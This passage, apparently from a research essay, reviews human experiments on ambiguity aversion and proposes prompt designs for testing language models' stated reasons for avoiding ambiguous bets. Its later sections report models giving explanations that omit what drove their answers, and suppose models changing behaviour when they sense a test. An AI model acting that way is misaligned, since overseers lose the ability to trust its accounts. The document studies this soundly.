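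Chen came closer to a neutral human source. In the paid part of the experiment, each participant put one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, into everyone else's virtual urn, which did not affect their own winnings. They then bet on heads, tails or one of the symbols to win 4 euros. Most bet on a symbol. In an earlier unpaid version with 418 people, the more popular symbol won, and people preferred the symbols to the coin in 14 of 16 sessions. Chen concludes that very few people, if any, are ambiguity averse to an economically meaningful extent.

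However, the design also gives people another reason to bet on a symbol, because anyone who expects it to be more common would see better odds in it than in the coin. In the unpaid version, people were much more likely to bet on the symbol they had sent, as they would be if they expected others to choose as they did. Chen accepts that better perceived odds may have outweighed a small dislike of ambiguity. Chen also compares the results with earlier research instead of with a group that faced an experimenter's urn, so the study does not show how much of the difference came from removing the experimenter.

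### Choosing the colour by coin flip

A simpler protection against rigging is to let the bettor pick the winning colour after someone has filled the urn. Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, gave 272 students envelopes with 36 slips of paper, of which 9 to 14 were red and the rest green or blue in unknown proportions. For each number of red slips, the students could bet $10 on any of the three colours. Only 8.1 percent consistently preferred red even when it had 11 slips or fewer, below the 12 each colour would have in an even mix. In separate sessions with 132 students, the experimenters chose the colour that competed with red, and about 24 percent showed the same preference for red.

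Charness and colleagues suggest that assigning the colour made students suspect the draw was rigged against them. Part of the gap could be noise, though. In the sessions with an assigned colour, students made three choices between two colours, so a student choosing at random would count as ambiguity averse 12.5 percent of the time. With three colours and six envelopes, the figure is about 1 percent. Students with a free choice of colour could also bet on whichever unknown colour they thought more common.

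There is a third possibility, based on an argument that Howard Raiffa made in 1961. Let *q* be the unknown share of red balls in a two-colour urn, and suppose the bettor tosses a fair coin, betting on red after heads and on black after tails. Then

P(win) = ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

The unknown *q* cancels, so the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn's mix of red and black. The worst case is then one half, so even a strict follower of the worst-case rule should value this plan as much as a bet with known even odds.

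With three colours, a student can toss a coin to choose between the two unknown ones. In the nail-board experiment, this would have given a ½ × 21/30, or 0.35, chance of winning, compared with 0.30 for green. Oechssler and Roomets assigned the colours because students who could choose might toss a coin in their heads and avoid the ambiguity. The 8.1 percent in the free-choice experiment could therefore mean that students trusted the envelopes, that they followed a hunch about the colours, or that they avoided the ambiguity in some such way.

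The argument requires that the person who fills the urn not know how the coin will land, or they could leave out the winning colour. It also requires the bettor to judge the whole plan in advance. Once the coin has landed on heads, the bettor holds an ordinary bet on red with a chance of *q*, and someone who applies the worst-case rule at that point values the bet as they would have without the coin. Other experiments would have to test whether people reason this way.

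### Hiding the loss

Testing for fear of criticism requires a different experiment, because losing can embarrass someone even when the urn isn't rigged. In their second and main experiment, with 140 students, Trautmann and colleagues concealed who had lost.

Every student won one of two films on DVD, *About a Boy* or *Catch Me if You Can*, each worth 7 euros. A pilot survey had shown that most students strongly preferred one film or the other, but nobody could easily guess which. Half of the students wrote down their preferred film in front of the experimenter. The rest kept their preference to themselves, so only they knew whether they had won the film they wanted.

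The students chose which film to label X and which to label O, then drew a card from one of two stacks. On every card in the first stack, three sides of a die led to X and three to O. On cards in the second stack, anywhere from zero to six sides led to X. The experimenter gave away one DVD whatever happened and did not know in advance which label stood for which film, so tricking the students would have been pointless and difficult. In two further groups, cards from the second stack, with its unknown odds, cost 50 cents less.

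| Preferred film | Students choosing known odds, same price | Students choosing known odds, unknown odds 50 cents cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the experimenter | 65% of 40 | 43% of 30 |
| Private | 33% of 40 | 17% of 30 |

Keeping students' film preferences private roughly halved ambiguity avoidance when both cards cost the same, and cut it from 43 to 17 percent when avoiding ambiguity cost 50 cents more. That is about a quarter of the 2.19 euros that students would pay on average to swap the wrong film for the right one. Indifferent students should have taken the cheaper card, so tie-breaking does not explain the drop from 43 to 17 percent.

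Private regret is an unlikely explanation of the difference, because students whose preference was private still learned which film they had won and could regret a loss. Trautmann and colleagues suggest that exposure to other people's criticism may be necessary for ambiguity aversion. A third experiment only partly supports this. Among 63 students whose choices the experimenter read aloud to a group, those who worried more about negative evaluation would pay an average of 2.91 euros more for the known bet than for the ambiguous one, compared with 1.28 euros more among the others. The choices of these two sets of students did not differ significantly.

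Chen raises a problem with the main experiment. The instructions stressed keeping the preference secret, which may have drawn attention to a conflict of interest. But that should have made the students more cautious, and those with a secret preference were less cautious.

### Where the results conflict

The rates below are comparable only within a row, because each experiment defined avoidance differently. Chen does not appear because that experiment had no comparison group.

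| Experiment | Change | Avoidance before | Avoidance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oechssler and Roomets | An untested machine determines the mix | 38% | 46% |
| Dominiak and Duersch | A friendly filler replaces the experimenter | 58% | 23% |
| Charness and colleagues | The bettor may choose the colour | 24% | 8% |
| Trautmann and colleagues | Only the bettor knows which prize is a loss | 65% | 33% |

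Fear of rigging does not seem to be necessary for avoidance. Nearly half of the students with the nail board bet on green, and 65 percent of the students who had announced their favourite film took the known odds even though the experimenter could gain nothing by cheating. Avoidance fell in two experiments after a change in who chose the mix or the colour, but these experiments also gave people a new reason to like the ambiguous bet, such as a helpful partner or a free choice of colour.

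The critical-observer explanation rests on a cleaner comparison, but it doesn't fit every result either. In the free-choice experiment the prize was money, which everyone wants, so the experimenters could tell who had lost, yet only 8 percent of participants avoided the unknown colours. The DVD students also had a free choice, in effect, because they decided which film each symbol stood for. When the experimenter knew their preference, 43 percent of them still paid 50 cents extra for known odds. None of these experiments varied both suspicion and observation, so they cannot show whether one matters only when the other is present. A tester can vary both in a language model with four versions of a prompt, one for each combination.

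### Prompts and tools without an adversary or a critic

The table lists two proposed versions of each human design. One is for the choice between the oak box and the pine box, with red and black balls. The other is for the agent that sends a job to a north or a south server, using a dispatch tool with documented or undocumented proportions.

| Condition | Pine box | Tool with undocumented proportions |
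|---|---|---|
| Neutral process | A new peg board, never tested, determined the number of red balls. | An untuned routing program set the proportions. |
| Free choice of colour | The player picks the winning colour after the box is sealed. | The agent picks the server for the data after the proportions are fixed. |
| Nobody gains from a loss | The organiser gives away one voucher either way, to this player or the next. | The provider charges the same whether or not the job succeeds. |
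| No reviewer | Only the player learns the colour of the ball. | A separate program repeats failed jobs, and no log links a failure to a tool. |

Each neutral process has to leave the odds unknown. If the prompt says that someone tossed a fair coin to determine the colour of every ball, the chance of winning is exactly one half, which removes the ambiguity as well as the suspicion. Chen notes the same problem in an experiment where blindfolded subjects filled an urn from a box of 50 red and 50 black chips. A peg board that nobody has tested avoids this, as the nail board did. An urn filled by uninvolved people also works, but a model's choices may reflect assumptions about which symbol people like, so the tester has to measure the premium for both symbols.

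Letting the model choose the colour protects it from rigging only if nobody can predict its choice. People vary, but a model may say "red" in 95 runs out of 100, and anyone who has watched it could rig the box against red, so the tester should record these choices. Assigning the colour by coin toss in the prompt would prevent this, but by Raiffa's argument it also gives the model a known one-half chance of winning. The premium could then fall whether the model's reason was rigging, the worst case or missing information, so the test wouldn't distinguish between them. The coin version is more useful for checking whether a model can follow Raiffa's argument at all.

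The tester can vary when the player chooses a colour to separate protection against rigging from the other benefits of choosing. In one version, the player announces a colour before a clerk fills the box. In the other, the player announces it just after the clerk has sealed the box. The player can follow a hunch about the colours in both versions, but the clerk can work against the announced colour only in the first. If the premium is 0.12 in the first version and 0.05 in the second, fear of rigging accounts for the difference of 0.07. The two prompts differ by a few words, and neither mentions cheating. The first version could create a suspicion that the original prompt did not, so the tester should also compare both with the original.

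Stating that the organiser gives away one voucher in every case removes the motive to cheat, whereas stating that "the organiser does not mind who wins" only describes an attitude. The prompt should not make the organiser want the player to win, because a helpful organiser might add winning balls. The friendly filler has this problem, which could push the premium below zero without showing that suspicion caused the original avoidance.

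The no-reviewer condition should hide only the result at first. The DVD experimenters saw which card each student took but didn't know who had lost, and that was enough to change the choices. A tester can also hide the result without lying to the model. The tester needs to know which box the model chose, so a promise that nobody will see the choice would be false. But the tester doesn't need to know the colour of the ball, so a program can draw it, send the result to the model and then delete it. A reader could still criticise the choice of an uncertain box without knowing how it turned out. If hiding the result has no effect, the tester can add a version that also hides individual choices, in which the program only adds each one to a running total.

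A tester can often change an agent's surroundings instead of describing them. In one version of the task, a supervisor might read the log at the end and comment on the choice of tool. The other version would end when the job is done, which removes the supervisor without telling the agent that nobody is watching.

### Checking that the edit worked

An edit meant to remove suspicion can create it. Stating that "nobody has rigged the pine box" raises a possibility that might not otherwise have come up, as the exercise by Curley and colleagues may have done for some of their participants. Describing how the box was filled is safer than denying that it was rigged. The tester can measure the difference by asking the model, under each version of the prompt, whether anyone could have arranged the balls against the player.

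Suppose the model answers yes in 30 of 100 conversations with the original prompt, 5 of 100 with the peg board and 45 of 100 with the denial. The peg board has reduced suspicion and the denial has increased it, so only the premium with the peg board tests the stated reason. If the model already answers no in all 100 original conversations, there was probably no suspicion to remove. If it nevertheless gave rigging a high weight among its stated reasons, that would conflict with its own answers.

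The model may also repeat what the prompt says without relying on it. If the prompt says that a peg board determined the mix, the model will probably name the peg board when asked, but it may still choose as if the box were rigged. A second bet can test whether it does. The first player wins on red, and the clerk knows this when filling the box. After the clerk seals the box, a second player arrives and wins on black from the same box. The tester finds the matching probability for each player in separate conversations.

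| What lies behind the avoidance | First player, red wins | Second player, black wins | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model expects the clerk to have left only 35 red balls | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| The model gives weight to the worst case for either colour | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

A model that thinks the clerk has cheated the first player should also think the second player has a good bet. If the prompt with the peg board still gives 0.35 and 0.65, the model's choices still imply that the box is short of red balls, whatever the model says about the peg board. The tester should then reverse the colours. If the choices still imply a shortage of red, the model has a fixed belief about red and is not expecting a trick.

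For the condition in which nobody gains, the tester asks who would be better off if the player lost. If the model names the organiser, it has missed or rejected the voucher arrangement. For free choice, the tester asks whether the mix could depend on the colour the player picked. Each question should offer "nobody" or "no" as an ordinary answer. The tester should exclude the choices from any conversation that includes one of these questions, because the question itself might prompt suspicion.

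A model may treat a statement that nobody is watching as the start of a test, because its training data may include many texts in which someone says this to see how another person behaves. It may then choose more carefully or give the answer the tester seems to want. The tester can ask the model who could find out that the player had lost and what the prompt is for. If the share of answers that describe a test rises from 20 to 70 percent after the tester adds the privacy sentence, a change in the premium may have nothing to do with blame.

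The students in the DVD experiment answered a similar question. After making their choice while their preference was private, they said whether the experimenter could have guessed that preference. Five of the 17 who had taken known odds thought so, compared with 4 of the 51 who had taken unknown odds. This fits the idea that people avoided ambiguity when they still felt exposed, but the students answered after choosing, so some may have been explaining their choice to themselves.

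A control sentence helps to separate the effect of privacy from the effect of mentioning secrecy. "Only the player learns the colour of the wrapping paper" has the same form as the sentence about the ball but gives no protection against blame. If it lowers the premium as much, the mention of secrecy is the more likely cause. The tester can also add a version with a named reviewer who learns the result and asks about it. Suppose the premium is 0.18 with the reviewer, 0.11 with no mention of one and 0.11 when the result is private. The model then responds to an explicit threat of criticism, but fear of criticism probably did not cause the avoidance in the original prompt.

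## Changing the stakes and granting information

A model's stated reason for avoiding the pine box may also be that too much was at risk, or that it had too little information about the mix. A tester can easily vary the stakes by changing the prize from $3 to $3,000 while keeping the balls the same. Varying the information is harder, because almost any information about the mix also changes how good the bet looks.

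### What larger stakes do to people

If people avoid ambiguity because they have a lot at stake, they should avoid it more as the prizes grow. An experiment at Addis Ababa University tested this by doubling the money. The top prize was 120 birr for 83 students, between a fifth and a quarter of what the typical participant spent in a month, and 240 birr for another 62. All chose between sure amounts and bets on urns of eight numbered balls, and they knew the contents of some urns but not others.

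The larger prizes made students more averse to ambiguity when they were likely to win, and possibly a little keener on it when they were unlikely to win. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the average attitude did not clearly change (p = 0.31). Because the researchers fitted a straight line to each student's answers, this average also describes a bet at even odds, as in Ellsberg's two-urn problem. The stakes could therefore affect a model's choices at other odds but not on a fifty-fifty bet. To check, the tester can fill the boxes with balls of ten colours and let nine of the colours win, which makes the benchmark for the matching probability 0.9 instead of 0.5.

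The Ethiopian students also became more cautious about bets with known odds, and larger increases in the stakes can change choices between such bets greatly. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) gave students in Nairobi choices from the Allais paradox, including one between a sure prize and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of five times as much, an 89 percent chance of the same prize and a 1 percent chance of nothing. When the sure prize was 100 shillings, less than a dollar, 14.8 percent of the students playing for real money took it. When it was 10,000 shillings, about a month's income for the median participant, 56.0 percent did. The odds in this choice were all known, so greater caution at high stakes does not by itself show that people mind unknown odds more.

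Losses have a different effect from large gains. In *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) gave 501 people €20 each and assigned them to bets that could add to this money, reduce it, or either. Participants picked their own colour before they learned anything about the experiment, which protected them against rigging. The table shows the groups that could only gain or only lose. For bets that could only lose money, the matching probability is the known chance of losing at which a person is indifferent between the known bet and the ambiguous one, so a value above the baseline indicates ambiguity aversion.

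| Bet | Chose known odds | Median matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning €20 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Even chance of losing €20 | 52% | 0.53 |
| One-in-ten chance of winning €20 | 42% | 0.12 |
| One-in-ten chance of losing €20 | 37% | 0.09 |

Only the first group avoided ambiguity more than chance would easily explain, and its median premium was just 0.02. If fear of losing money caused the avoidance, the second group should have avoided ambiguity at least as much.

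Kocher and colleagues classified between 63 and 78 percent of the people in these four groups as neutral. The rest tended to avoid ambiguity when they faced an even chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss, and to prefer it in the other two groups. But excluding the neutral people left only 17 to 26 in each group for the direct choice, and the researchers had selected them by their answers to a closely related question. In the group with a small chance of a loss, 63 percent of all participants chose the unknown odds, compared with 28 percent of the 25 who were not neutral.

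Turning a prize into a penalty therefore changes more than the size of the stake, so it is safer to compare a small gain with a large gain and a small loss with a large loss. For losses, the ambiguity premium is the matching probability minus 0.5, because the model now gives something up by accepting a higher chance of losing.

### What can count as a stake for a model

The models in *Sparks of Rationality* took the known urn almost every time, whatever the prize, perhaps because a language model keeps none of its winnings. In a test, a stake can be anything the model will accept worse odds to gain or protect. Four kinds seem practical, and each has a complication.

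| Stake | Small version | Large version | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical money | $3 | $3,000 | The model may reason that it cannot receive money |
| Task score | 1 point out of 100 | 50 points out of 100 | Points from several bets may offset each other |
| Budget | A failed job costs 1 of 100 credits | A failed job costs 90 of 100 credits | A failure may leave too little for a second attempt |
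| Harm to a user | The user loses a file that has a backup | The user loses the only copy | The model may expect blame or follow a general rule of caution |

Research on people gives some support for using hypothetical money. When the students in Nairobi imagined the larger prize, 47.8 percent said they would take the sure amount. That was much closer to the 56.0 percent who took it when the larger prize was real than to the 14.8 percent who took it when the real prize was small. In the other half of the Allais paradox, where both options were gambles, students underestimated their own caution. Only 17.0 percent said they would choose the safer gamble, but 31.8 percent chose it for real. These comparisons are possible because the same kind of person can also play for real money, whereas a test on a model shows only how it responds to a description of money.

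A task score can be a real stake, not just a described one, if a program actually counts the points, but adding up the scores from several bets can cancel out the ambiguity. Suppose the model bets once on red and once on black from the pine box, for one point each. As with Raiffa's coin toss, the unknown share of red cancels out, so the expected total is one point whatever the box contains. Scoring only one decision, chosen at random, has the same effect. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports that about half of the ambiguity-averse people in an experiment treated their separate choices as a single problem, so this method could make them look neutral. Each conversation should contain one bet, with a score that depends on that bet alone.

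A budget suits agents because running out of credits has consequences within the task, but it can also create a threshold. An agent that starts with 100 credits and needs 20 to finish may treat a loss of 79 as tolerable and a loss of 81 as a disaster, so doubling the loss may have no effect on its choice or a large effect. Harm to a user is probably closest to a serious real-world stake, but it also gives the user a reason to complain. If the premium rises, the tester should repeat the test with an outcome that no one can trace to the agent's choice.

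Before changing the stakes of an ambiguous bet, the tester should check that the model responds to stakes when the odds are known. For example, it should prefer a 50 percent chance of $3,000 to a 60 percent chance of $3. If it takes the 60 percent chance, it is ignoring the size of the prize, and the tester can't learn from an unchanged ambiguity premium whether the model avoided ambiguity because too much was at risk.

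### High stakes without ordinary risk aversion

If a model avoids ambiguity because "too much is at risk," its ambiguity premium should shrink as the stakes shrink and nearly disappear when the outcome is trivial. A smaller premium does not imply a greater willingness to gamble, since a risk-averse model may prefer $30 for certain to an even chance of $100, yet be indifferent between that gamble and one for $100 with unknown odds.

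The tester can separate the two by changing both boxes' prizes in the same way. If only the pine box's prize fell, the oak box would pay more and become the better bet. If only the pine box's prize rose, the model might take the pine box for the money.

Measuring what sure amount each bet is worth can also be misleading. Suppose a model treats the unknown bet as a 0.40 chance of winning. It values a $1 prize in proportion to the money, but values large sums by their square root, which is a simple form of risk aversion. For a $100 prize, the sure amount *c* that it finds as good as a bet with chance *p* satisfies

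√c = p × √100

| Prize | Sure amount worth as much as the known bet | Sure amount worth as much as the unknown bet | Matching probability | Ambiguity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| $100 | $25 | $16 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The premium is still 0.10. The unknown bet has fallen from 40 percent of the prize to 16 percent, but the known bet has also lost value. A tester who assumed that the model was risk-neutral would read $16 as a matching probability of 0.16 and report a premium of 0.34. Gneezy, Imas and List (2015), in *Estimating Individual Ambiguity Aversion*, found that people's ambiguity aversion also looked significantly larger when the analysis assumed that they were risk-neutral.

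Even a premium that rises with the prize may have a more specific cause, such as suspicion of cheating. An organiser who pays the prize has much more reason to cheat over $3,000 than over $3. The tester can check for this by combining each of two prizes with each of two ways of filling the pine box, as in this invented example.

| Who or what determines the mix | Premium with a $3 prize | Premium with a $3,000 prize |
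|---|---|---|
| The organiser, who pays the prize | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| A peg board that nobody has tested | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The larger prize raises the premium by 0.10 when the organiser fills the box, but by only 0.01 when the peg board does. A model that gave the stakes as its reason would be right that they mattered, but they mattered mainly because they gave the organiser a motive to cheat. If the premium had risen by 0.10 in both cases, the size of the possible loss would have been a better explanation.

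### Information that leaves the bet ambiguous

If a model's stated reason for avoiding the pine box is a lack of information, telling it how many red balls the box holds doesn't test that reason. Doing so removes the ambiguity, so the avoidance should vanish whatever caused it. If the tester reveals 60 winning balls, even a model whose avoidance had nothing to do with missing information will switch, because the pine box is now better.

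A more useful edit describes how the box was filled without giving the odds. The prompt could say that a worker poured in balls from two sacks without counting them. The odds are still unknown, so if a model avoided the box because it lacked the odds, its premium should not change. If the premium falls by more than it does after a control edit, the model may have been reacting to the lack of any account of the box.

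Another edit is to describe completely how the pine box is filled. For example, a clerk draws one of 101 tickets, numbered from 0 to 100, and puts that many red balls in the box. The mix remains unknown, but the average ticket is 50, so the chance of drawing red is exactly one half. If a model avoided the box because it lacked the odds, it should now be indifferent. If it avoided the box because there might be no red balls, it may still avoid it, since ticket 0 is as likely as any other. This edit distinguishes the two reasons, which full disclosure of the mix cannot do.

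The tickets also prevent rigging, so the tester should compare this version with the peg board, which prevents rigging but leaves the odds unknown. The tester should also ask the model for the overall chance of winning in separate conversations, because a model that cannot work out that the chance is one-half still lacks the information it asked for.

People often have trouble with such two-stage bets. *A tale of two ambiguities* (Borozan, Cannito and Luppi, 2022) reports that people chose differently when betting on simultaneous draws from two urns with known contents than when betting on one known urn. Their choices in the two-urn bets were strongly correlated with their choices under ambiguity. So some apparent ambiguity aversion may be aversion to complicated odds. If a model states that the ticket bet has a one-half chance of winning and still pays to avoid it, missing odds are a poor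 explanation for its choice.

### A few draws from the box

A small sample supplies information gradually. The tester lets the model see several balls from the pine box, each of which the clerk returns before drawing the next. If every share of red balls was equally likely at first, then after *y* red balls in *n* draws, the expected share and its variance are

mean = (y + 1) / (n + 2)

variance = (y + 1)(n − y + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)]

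The variance measures how widely the plausible shares are spread. A sample with equal numbers of red and black balls changes only this spread. An unbalanced sample also changes the odds, because two red balls in three draws raise the expected share of red to 0.60.

| Balls that the model sees | Expected share of red | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 1 red, 1 black | 0.50 | 0.050 |
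| 3 red, 3 black | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| 5 red, 5 black | 0.50 | 0.019 |

People respond to such samples. In an experiment at a European business school, 98 students each considered eleven covered urns and saw between one and twelve draws from each urn but one. The researchers measured matching probabilities for both colours. Aversion grew with the variance on average and for 73 of the students, but fell for 23. Forty students liked the unknown urn when they had seen a lot of it and disliked it when they had seen little.

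However, these urns were not fully ambiguous. The instructions explained that a die had determined the contents of each one, with every mix equally likely, so a student could in principle have calculated an exact chance for every bet, as with the numbered tickets. The result shows that people care how widely the possible mixes are spread, but the students may have disliked the spread rather than the absence of known odds.

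If a model cites missing information, its premium should fall step by step from the first row of the table to the last. The strict worst case hardly changes. Because the clerk returns each ball, five red draws could all be the same ball, and the box could still hold only one red ball in 100. A worst-case model that considers every possible mix should therefore keep most of its premium. One that ignores very unlikely mixes would also lower its premium after seeing the sample, so a fall in the premium fits missing information best but does not rule out a milder worst-case rule.

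The tester also needs a version that adds facts unrelated to the balls' colours. The prompt could state that the balls in the pine box are beech, weigh 20 grams each and are numbered 1 to 100, in a passage as long as the description of the sample. If these facts lower the premium as much as the balanced sample does, the model is probably responding to the amount of text about the box.

### Information that somebody else has, or that comes too late

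*Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion* (Klein, Cerully and colleagues, 2010) summarises a proposal by Deborah Frisch and Jonathan Baron that people particularly dislike lacking information that others know, that others can manipulate, or that they may learn later themselves. It gives the example that parents are less willing to vaccinate a child when nobody has specified which children suffer side effects.

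The tester can vary who learns the count, and when, without changing the odds by using three versions of the prompt. In the first, nobody has counted the balls and nobody ever will. In the second, the clerk has counted them but is not allowed to tell the player the result. In the third, nobody has counted them yet, but the clerk will count them in front of the player after the draw. In all three, the player picks the winning colour after the box is sealed, so the clerk in the second version cannot use the count to cheat.

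Promising to count the balls after the draw is an especially useful test because the stated reasons predict different effects. If the model avoids the pine box only because an unknown mix makes it harder to choose well, the premium should stay the same, since the count comes too late to help. If the reason is never finding out the mix, the premium should fall. If the reason is fear of regret, the premium should rise, because the count could reveal that the pine box was a bad bet. These predictions assume that the clerk counts the balls whichever box the model chooses. Otherwise the model could choose the pine box just to learn the mix, or the oak box to avoid learning it.

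### Putting a price on the information

The tester can also sell information instead of giving it away. The amount the model pays can then be compared with the information's value to someone who only wants to win, which can be calculated. Suppose drawing a red ball wins $100. The chance of drawing red from the oak box is known to be 0.5, and every share *q* of red balls in the pine box is equally likely. Without further information, both boxes have an expected win of $50.

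A player who learns *q* before choosing takes the pine box when *q* is above one half and the oak box when it is below. The expected win is then

$100 × (∫₀^½ ½ dq + ∫_½^1 q dq) = $100 × (0.25 + 0.375) = $62.50

The information is therefore worth $12.50 before the choice and nothing afterwards, when it can no longer change which box the player has. The calculation assumes that red always wins. A player who could also pick the colour after learning the mix would expect to win $75, and the information would be worth $25.

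If the player sees one ball before choosing, a red ball raises the pine box's expected chance to two thirds, and a black ball lowers it to one third. Taking the pine box after red and the oak box after black gives an expected win of $58.33, so seeing one ball is worth $8.33, two thirds of the value of knowing the whole mix.

A model's dislike of ambiguity changes these values, sometimes lowering them. Under the strict worst-case rule, the oak box is worth $50, and learning the mix adds nothing because, in the worst case, the pine box turns out to be poor and the player takes the oak box anyway. Ellsberg's milder rule gives a value between the extremes. With a confidence of ρ = 0.8 in the best estimate, the unknown bet scores 0.8 × $50 = $40, so the ambiguity premium is 0.10. The option to choose after seeing the mix scores 0.8 × $62.50 + 0.2 × $50 = $60.

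| How the model decides | Highest price before the choice | Highest price after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| By expected winnings | $12.50 | $0 |
| By Ellsberg's rule with ρ = 0.8 | $10 | $0 |
| By the strict worst-case rule | $0 | $0 |
| By expected winnings, with a further dislike of not knowing | Possibly more than $12.50 | More than $0 |

A model that pays $8 to learn the mix before choosing has not shown that it dislikes ambiguity, because a player who cares only about winning would pay that too. But the payment is evidence against the strict worst-case rule. Paying after the choice is better evidence of a wish to know the mix for its own sake, though it doesn't show that this wish made the model choose the oak box. To find that out, the tester has to check whether promising a later count lowers the premium.

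Many textbooks contain calculations like this one, so a model that recognises the problem may give the correct price when asked. The tester should instead offer the information at a fixed price, such as $2 or $15, and record whether the model buys it. The price should come out of the winnings in a way that does not affect the choice of box.

Suppose an agent earns 100 credits for a successful job and can spend 5 on a call that returns the undocumented tool's exact proportions. By the same calculation, the call is worth buying before the agent sends the job. Buying it afterwards wastes credits, provided that nobody will use the tool again. The prompt should make clear that nobody will, because it is sensible to pay for information about a tool the user will need tomorrow.

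### Knowing the subject and comparing the boxes

People sometimes prefer a bet without stated odds when they feel they know the subject. Klein and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which Chip Heath and Amos Tversky asked people to predict American football games over five weeks and to rate their knowledge of each game. The participants could then bet on their prediction or on a lottery with the same chance of winning. Those who felt knowledgeable preferred to bet on their prediction when they thought it was at least as likely to be right as wrong. Heath and Tversky called this the *competence hypothesis*.

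People can also influence the result of a skill-based bet more than that of a lottery, so the preference might come from a sense of control. Klein and colleagues tried to separate these influences. In one experiment, 153 students took ten knowledge tests and were falsely told that they had averaged 60 percent. They then chose between a game of chance with uncertain odds, a quiz with one question from each test, and a quiz that might draw more questions from some tests than from others. The second quiz was more ambiguous because the students knew that their scores ranged from 20 to 100 percent but not which tests the computer would use.

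Of the students, 58 percent chose the even quiz, 26 percent the uneven quiz, and 15 percent the game of chance. Most therefore preferred skill to chance, but they also preferred less ambiguity. Students made similar choices on behalf of another person with the same scores. However, the experimenter had stressed that the chances of winning the even quiz were high, so some students may have chosen it because it seemed easier to win.

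A tester can adapt the football study by letting a model bet on its own answers to factual questions. In separate conversations, the model first states how likely each answer is to be right. If it says 70 percent, the alternative to betting on that answer is drawing from a box in which 70 of 100 balls win. Half of the questions should come from subjects the model rates as familiar and half from subjects it rates as unfamiliar. Neither kind comes with objective odds, so if the model bets on its answers in familiar subjects but takes the box in unfamiliar ones at the same stated confidence, a lack of objective odds cannot be its whole reason for avoiding a bet. The tester should also check how often the answers are right, because if those in familiar subjects are right more often than the model predicted, betting on them is better than taking the box.

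Missing information may also seem more important when people compare an option with one they know more about. Craig Fox and Tversky called this *comparative ignorance*. According to a research summary by Borozan and colleagues, people who see an ambiguous bet alone value it about as highly as an equivalent bet with known odds, but people who see both value the known bet more highly. Later studies suggest that the comparison mostly makes the known bet look better and does little to make the ambiguous one look worse.

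A matching probability cannot reveal this effect, because measuring it always requires presenting the two boxes together. The tester can instead find the smallest sure payment the model would take in place of each bet, using some conversations that mention only one box and others that mention both.

| What the model sees | Oak box | Pine box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box in each conversation | $44 | $43 | $1 |
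| Both boxes in one conversation | $50 | $42 | $8 |

In this invented example, the oak box gains $6 from the comparison and the pine box loses only $1. If a model explained its choice by saying that it lacked information about the pine box, it would leave out something important, because it lacked the same information when it saw the pine box alone and still valued that box almost as highly as the oak one.

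## When the stated reason and the cause come apart

A model may explain its choice of the oak box by correctly stating that it lacks information about the pine box, even though it chose mainly because the two were presented side by side. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens when models avoid ambiguity, but researchers have compared stated reasons with causes for other decisions, including hiring and medical diagnosis. Some found explanations that omitted the strongest influence on the decision, while others found that explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next.

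### Explanations that leave out the cause

Two studies from 2023 introduced the main methods, and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings. Turpin and colleagues found that models' explanations omit features that influenced their answers, such as a cue that pushes the model towards one option. Lanham and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning that models write before answering, or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the answers did not reliably depend on that reasoning.

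Stronger models follow planted cues less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a test that relies on tricking a model has nothing to measure once the trick stops working. A test of ambiguity avoidance doesn't need to trick the model, but it too would have nothing to measure if newer models no longer avoided ambiguity.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, made ordinary changes to a question instead of planting cues. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 runs. Its explanations often cited the candidates' skills, traits and ages, but never their gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70 percent of runs and still never mentioned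 gender.

The full method measures how much each feature of a question affects the model's answers and how often the explanations cite that feature. Another language model writes the edited questions. If *P* is the model's distribution of answers before an edit and *P′* is the distribution afterwards, the size of the effect is

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. Matton and colleagues average this over the possible edits to a feature. An explanation scores well if features with large effects are also the ones it cites most, which they measure with a correlation.

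This measure ignores direction, which is a drawback for choices between boxes. Suppose a model takes the oak box in half of its runs. An edit that lowers this share to 20 percent and one that raises it to 80 percent both have an effect of 0.19. If the edit was supposed to remove the model's suspicion of the pine box, only the fall supports the stated reason. The tester should therefore use the shift in the ambiguity premium, which keeps the sign.

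The correlation between the points a model gives its reasons and the effects of removing them can still be useful. In the invented example with rigging, blame and stakes, the model gave these reasons 50, 20 and 20 points, but removing them lowered the premium by 0.01, 0.07 and 0.00. The correlation is −0.38, so reasons with more points tended to have smaller effects, but three reasons are too few for a stable estimate. Matton and colleagues faced the same problem and pooled results across questions, assuming that similar features have effects of similar size.

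They also assume that each feature can change without affecting the others. This is reasonable for a candidate's age and gender, but raising the lowest possible number of winning balls in the pine box also gives information about the mix.

On questions about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, they gave misleading accounts of which evidence had affected their answers. The explanations cited sensible considerations but left out another influence. These are old models, but a model that cites missing information about the pine box could also be leaving out another influence on its choice.

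### Knowing what would change the choice

A model that can correctly explain its choice should be able to identify what would change it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this with seven models and three kinds of prediction. In one, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers then asked the model to edit the person's details so that its prediction would change, and checked in a new conversation whether it did. They had collected the model's predictions for every combination of details, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

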